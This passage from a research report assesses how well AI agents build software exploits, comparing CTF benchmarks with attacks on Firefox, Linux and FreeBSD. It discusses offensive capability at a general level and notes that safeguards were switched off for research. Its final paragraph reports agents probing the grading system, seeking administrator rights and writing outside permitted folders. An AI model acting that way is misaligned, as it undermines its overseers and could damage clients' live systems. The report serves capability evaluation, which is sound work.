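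McFadyen and colleagues also report results for The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 milestones and a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, which the researchers attribute to limited ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the milestones. Longer runs can therefore help a strong agent complete many dependent steps without making a weaker one capable of the same attack.

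None of these studies varies the number of memory-corruption bugs in a chain while keeping the rest of the task the same. An agent could be good at each exploit separately and still fail at a browser chain such as Fullchain, where the first exploit must leave the browser working for the second.

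## How competition targets differ from hardened production software

A CTF author builds a target that a good player can break within a day or two. The makers of browsers and operating systems spend years trying to keep everyone out, so success in CTFs may not carry over to their software. By May 2026 the strongest models had exploited real browser engines and kernels, but most of the published successes either involved targets with some protections removed or were reported only by the model's developer.

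### How the targets differ

| | CTF challenge | Production software | Easier for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug and solution | The author guarantees both | Neither may exist | CTF |
| Code size | Usually small | Up to millions of lines | Depends on the task |
| Protections | The author chooses them | Usually on, but with gaps | Usually CTF |
| Security boundaries | Usually one | Often several | CTF |
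| Crashes | The target restarts | A crash may end the attack | CTF |
| Version | One fixed copy | Many versions and settings | CTF |
| Defenders | None, except in attack/defense | People and software may notice the attack | CTF |
| Success signal | A correct flag | Depends on the type of bug | Usually CTF |

With a real bug, an agent has to judge whether an exploit is possible. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a bug unexploitable. Opus 4.7 exploited 7 bugs, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Some of Opus 4.7's decisions to stop may have been correct, because the researchers did not have a working exploit for every bug.

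The agent may also have to find the bug first, which can take many runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic staff, describes about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. That bug lets an attacker crash a machine over the network but not control it.

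Code size is a smaller obstacle for agents than for people. Include Security describes a typical challenge as a single program, a web application with fewer than ten routes, or about 200 lines of encryption code, whereas professional testers may face millions of lines. Yet Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found its first memory flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. Over the two-week project, they used the model to scan nearly 6,000 files.

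A large program may even offer an agent more ways in than a small CTF program, because it contains more bugs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each task supplied one bug, but agents often captured the flag through another. GPT-5.5 used the supplied bug for 120 of its 210 flags, and Mythos Preview used it for 157 of its 226. In some runs, the agent decided that the supplied bug was useless and searched the code for a new one.

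Production software also has gaps in its protections. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The bug gave complete control of a machine to anyone who could reach its file-sharing service. FreeBSD does not randomise the address of its kernel, and the vulnerable function had no stack canary, so the exploit didn't need an address leak, the stage where agents failed most often in the Ricerca study. In that respect, the FreeBSD server was an easier target than many CTF challenges.

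Most competition challenges have only one security boundary, whereas an attacker targeting a modern browser usually has to get past several, as players did in the Fullchain challenge.

An exploit that works on one copy of a program may fail on another. CTF organisers usually give players the exact program that runs on the server. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, expect that rebuilding the Linux kernel with different settings would break the exploits they describe. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, all of which failed because the grader changed the memory layout between rounds. The grader did not change the version of the program, so the successful exploits might still fail on a different version.

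Almost all the evidence leaves out defenders. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit could avoid security monitoring or whether an attacker could keep access afterwards. Attack/defense competitions are slightly more realistic, since rivals can study the traffic and patch the bug.

Agents looking for memory bugs get a success signal almost as clear as a flag. A memory checker stops the program at the first invalid access, which confirms that the error is real. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports they sent to Mozilla about Firefox described genuine bugs, but not all of these were security problems. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs Claude found and counted 22 of them as security flaws. No automatic checker can reliably tell mistakes in a program's logic, such as a page that shows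 data to the wrong user, from intended behaviour.

### What free retries are worth

Suppose an exploit works 10% of the time, and a failure only crashes a target that then restarts. In 50 tries, the chance of capturing the flag at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Now suppose an attack on a real system needs three linked bugs, the exploit for each works 90% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. The chance of success is:

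0.9³ ≈ 73%

The second attacker has far better exploits but is less likely to succeed. The table adds a chain of three unreliable exploits.

| Attack | One try | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit that works 10% of the time | 10% | 99.5% |
| Three linked exploits that each work 10% of the time | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Three linked exploits that each work 90% of the time | 73% | Almost 100% |

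Fifty tries without penalty are therefore enough to make one unreliable exploit look reliable, but not a chain of three such exploits. For a three-exploit chain to have a 90% chance of working on a single try, each exploit would have to work about 96.5% of the time. These figures assume that the exploits succeed or fail independently, but one exploit can make the next harder, as in Fullchain.

The difference is smaller while an attacker is developing an exploit. Anyone can download Firefox or Linux and crash a private copy as often as necessary, so retries are limited only in the final attack. If the attacker has no copy to practise on, as with a company's internal service, retries are limited throughout. Some real services also restart automatically after a crash, although repeated crashes may attract attention.

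Lee and Brumley's grader rewarded reliability by giving credit only if a submission worked in three rounds in a row. An exploit that works 90% of the time would pass about 73% of the time, and one that works 10% of the time would pass once in a thousand. Agents could submit as often as they liked, but 50 submissions would give the weaker exploit only about a 5% chance of passing. The agents were less consistent than the exploits the grader accepted. For a typical bug that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it succeeded in two of three runs.

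### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix bugs in real open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the August 2025 final, in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The scored projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had written most of the bugs, modelling them on older ones.

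To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. In a pwn challenge, this would complete only the second of the five stages. A proof earned at most 2 points and a patch at most 6, because the competition focused on defence. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, did involve binary exploitation, but on a special operating system.

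The published percentages differ because DARPA recounted the bugs planted in the final and revised the total from 70 to 63. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, uses the original total and gives 54 bugs found (77%) and 43 patched (61%). The corrected version of DARPA’s *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% found and 68% patched for the same bugs.

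The teams patched 43 of the 63 planted bugs, or 68%. The article also says that they patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but they found 54, so that share would be 80%. All these figures combine the results of seven teams, so they do not show what any one system could do. DARPA compares them with 37% found and 25% patched in the 2024 semifinal, which used a different set of 59 planted bugs, so the improvement may partly reflect a change in difficulty.

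The systems also found 18 bugs that the organisers had not planted, 6 in C code and 12 in Java. This is good evidence that they could find unknown flaws in real projects. But Java normally prevents the kind of memory corruption that pwn challenges depend on, so most of these bugs have little bearing on exploit chains.

A large program can hinder an automated system because, although a model may be able to read a huge codebase quickly, the system still has to build and run the program to test an exploit. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score in the competition to how reliably the systems kept running. Two teams fell behind partway through, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built.

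### Benchmarks on real software

Several benchmarks use known bugs from real software, but many of them don't measure multi-stage exploits. Lee and Brumley compare three of the best known, including CVE-Bench and BountyBench. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and the best agents in its original study exploited up to 13% of them. Lee and Brumley argue that such a web attack is essentially a single step, because the agent either gets the data or doesn't. BountyBench uses 40 bugs for which companies had paid rewards, and scores finding, exploiting and patching separately.

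CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 bugs from 188 projects. An agent succeeds if it writes an input that reproduces the bug, usually by crashing the program. The best agent in the original study scored 20%. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. A high score doesn't show that a model can use a crash to take control of a program, although the article describes the benchmark as a test of exploiting software.

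The scores are also hard to compare over time. Ben Asher and colleagues say that Opus 4.5 was already close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025, yet its successor scored 66.6%. The tests may have allowed different numbers of attempts, which could explain the discrepancy.

Comparing results on CyberGym and ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to exploit a bug than to reproduce it. ExploitGym took most of its 520 ordinary-program tasks from CyberGym and gave the agent an input that already triggered the bug. With protections off, Opus 4.6 exploited 12 of the 520 (2%) and Mythos Preview exploited 107 (21%), though both had reproduced most of the bugs in CyberGym. The two sets are not identical and some of the bugs may be unexploitable, but small differences between the sets can't explain a gap this large.

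The effect of protections also varied between kinds of target. The table totals the successes of all seven models, so it may count the same bug more than once.

| Target | Exploits without protections | Exploits with protections | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 246 | 37 | 15% |
| V8 browser engine | 87 | 20 | 23% |
| Linux kernel | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Surprisingly, exploits for the kernel, the hardest target, survived most often. One reason may be that almost all of them came from the two strongest models, which were also the best at getting past protections. The kernel set also includes bugs that people had already exploited in Google's kernelCTF competition, so those had a known solution, as ordinary CTF challenges do. The V8 tasks ran the engine by itself rather than inside Chrome, so even an exploit that survived would be only part of an attack on the whole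 browser.

The models in this test were also less restricted than the public versions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their safeguards for approved research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) covers similar targets, with 344 bugs from V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The researchers' runs also uncovered three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 reward from Google. A reward that large is good outside evidence that agents can find important bugs, but the benchmark tests whether agents can trigger a bug, not whether they can exploit it.

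### Exploits against browsers and operating systems

Anthropic's two reports make the strongest claims about attacks on production software. The table compares them with the two academic benchmarks that required a complete exploit.

| Source and target | Protections | Separate bugs | Result and reliability | Human help | Who checked the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Asher and colleagues: Opus 4.6 on Firefox's engine | Process sandbox and some others removed | One at a time | 2 successes in several hundred runs | Known bugs supplied | Anthropic |
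| Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview on Firefox's engine | Process sandbox and some others removed | One at a time | 181 successes, exact number of runs not given | Known bugs supplied | Anthropic |
| Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview on an unnamed browser | On | Four | One chain, reliability not given | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview on Linux, from a local account | On | Two to four | Nearly a dozen chains, reliability not given | None reported | Anthropic |
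| Carlini and colleagues: Mythos Preview on FreeBSD, over the network | FreeBSD's own, with gaps | One | One exploit, reliability not given | None after the first prompt | Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues: Mythos Preview on programs, V8 and Linux | Standard ones on | One supplied | 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without protections, one attempt each | Bug and triggering input supplied | AI judge, after a correct flag |
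| Lee and Brumley: Mythos Preview on V8 alone | V8's own on | One supplied | 18 of 41 bugs, typically in 2 of 3 runs | Bug and patch supplied | Automatic checks |

Results in the Firefox tests changed quickly. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits at a total cost of about $4,000, and Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than exploiting them. The same model had solved 11 of 28 pwn challenges in the Ricerca study, so its moderate success in competitions did not carry over to a browser engine, even one without its usual sandbox. A month later, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test and came close another 29 times.

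The 181 successes are successful runs, several of them on the same flaw, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports. They cover only the first part of a browser attack. Ben Asher and colleagues say that Firefox's remaining protections would have stopped the exploits from Opus 4.6, and the same test could not show whether Mythos Preview would have got past them.

The four-bug browser chain is a better test of planning because it escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. But the report is unclear about how much people contributed. One passage describes such an exploit as the model's own work. Another says that for several browsers the model built the first part alone, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more serious. In one of those cases, they added a sandbox escape and an exploit that gained control of the kernel. The report does not say whether this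 is the same chain.

The Linux results are the clearest claimed example of chaining without human help. Mythos Preview repeatedly went from an ordinary account to administrator access by combining bugs that each did only one useful thing, such as reading or changing kernel memory. It also found many bugs that an outsider could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of protection. A remote attacker also usually gets less information back from the kernel than a local program does, which may make a failed stage harder to diagnose.

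The model did well on older Linux bugs too. The researchers gave it 100 known vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One exploit that needed several steps took less than a day and cost under $2,000. However, both exploits that the report describes in detail need a permission that most well-protected machines disable. In a few cases the model also referred to published instructions for the bug, so some of its success may depend on material that would not exist for a new vulnerability.

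Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, none of which was guaranteed to contain a bug. The model took full control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so in none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker could ignore the failures. A CTF score does not measure how much fruitless searching a real attack may require.

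Outsiders could check very little of this when the report appeared, because more than 99% of the bugs were still unfixed. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its files so that it could later prove it had them in April 2026, but the fingerprints don't show that the exploits work. The FreeBSD exploit is easier to check because the bug is public. An independent company had also exploited that bug with Opus 4.6, but with human guidance.

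The academic benchmarks provide the best outside support, though neither was fully independent of Anthropic. Wang and colleagues worked with the company on their Mythos Preview results, and the company used its own Claude Code as the only judge of those runs. Lee and Brumley needed Anthropic's permission to use the model, but they checked its results automatically, without relying on anyone's judgment. In one case, the model completed an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same bug had rejected as too complicated to work reliably.

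Publicly available models did far worse in that test. Their only complete exploit came from GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's own coding tool, which succeeded on one of the 41 bugs at a cost of $17.80. These results support the claim that Mythos Preview can build long exploits against a well-protected engine, but they do not confirm the claims about whole browsers, where the attacker has more boundaries to cross.

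### Professional security testing

Include Security, which companies hire to attack their systems with permission, argues that CTF results transfer only partly to this work. A CTF has one goal and usually one intended route, while a professional tester searches a large system for many separate faults, often without a local copy to experiment on. The tester also has to judge each finding, because a page that looks exposed may be public on purpose, and then explain how serious each problem is for that client.

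These differences are real, although the company has an interest in concluding that clients still need human testers. Not all of them make exploitation itself harder. An agent's ability to chain four bugs depends little on whether it can write a clear report or knows the client's business.

Include Security also suggests that successful AI bug-hunting often turns a real problem into something closer to a CTF challenge. Anthropic's method fits this description. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain a serious bug, then assigned each agent a different file. Each agent worked on a private copy of the software that it could crash freely, often with a memory checker to confirm its findings. People can therefore give an agent a small task, a clear way to check its results and repeated attempts, even in large, real software.

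An agent that goes beyond the agreed targets may cause serious harm on a client's live system, while in a CTF the worst penalty is probably disqualification. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and recorded 21 serious findings in which agents examined the grading system, tried to gain administrator rights or tried to write outside their permitted folder. Some of these agents may only have been trying to install a tool. The test environment blocked every attempt, but a client's network may not have the same restrictions.
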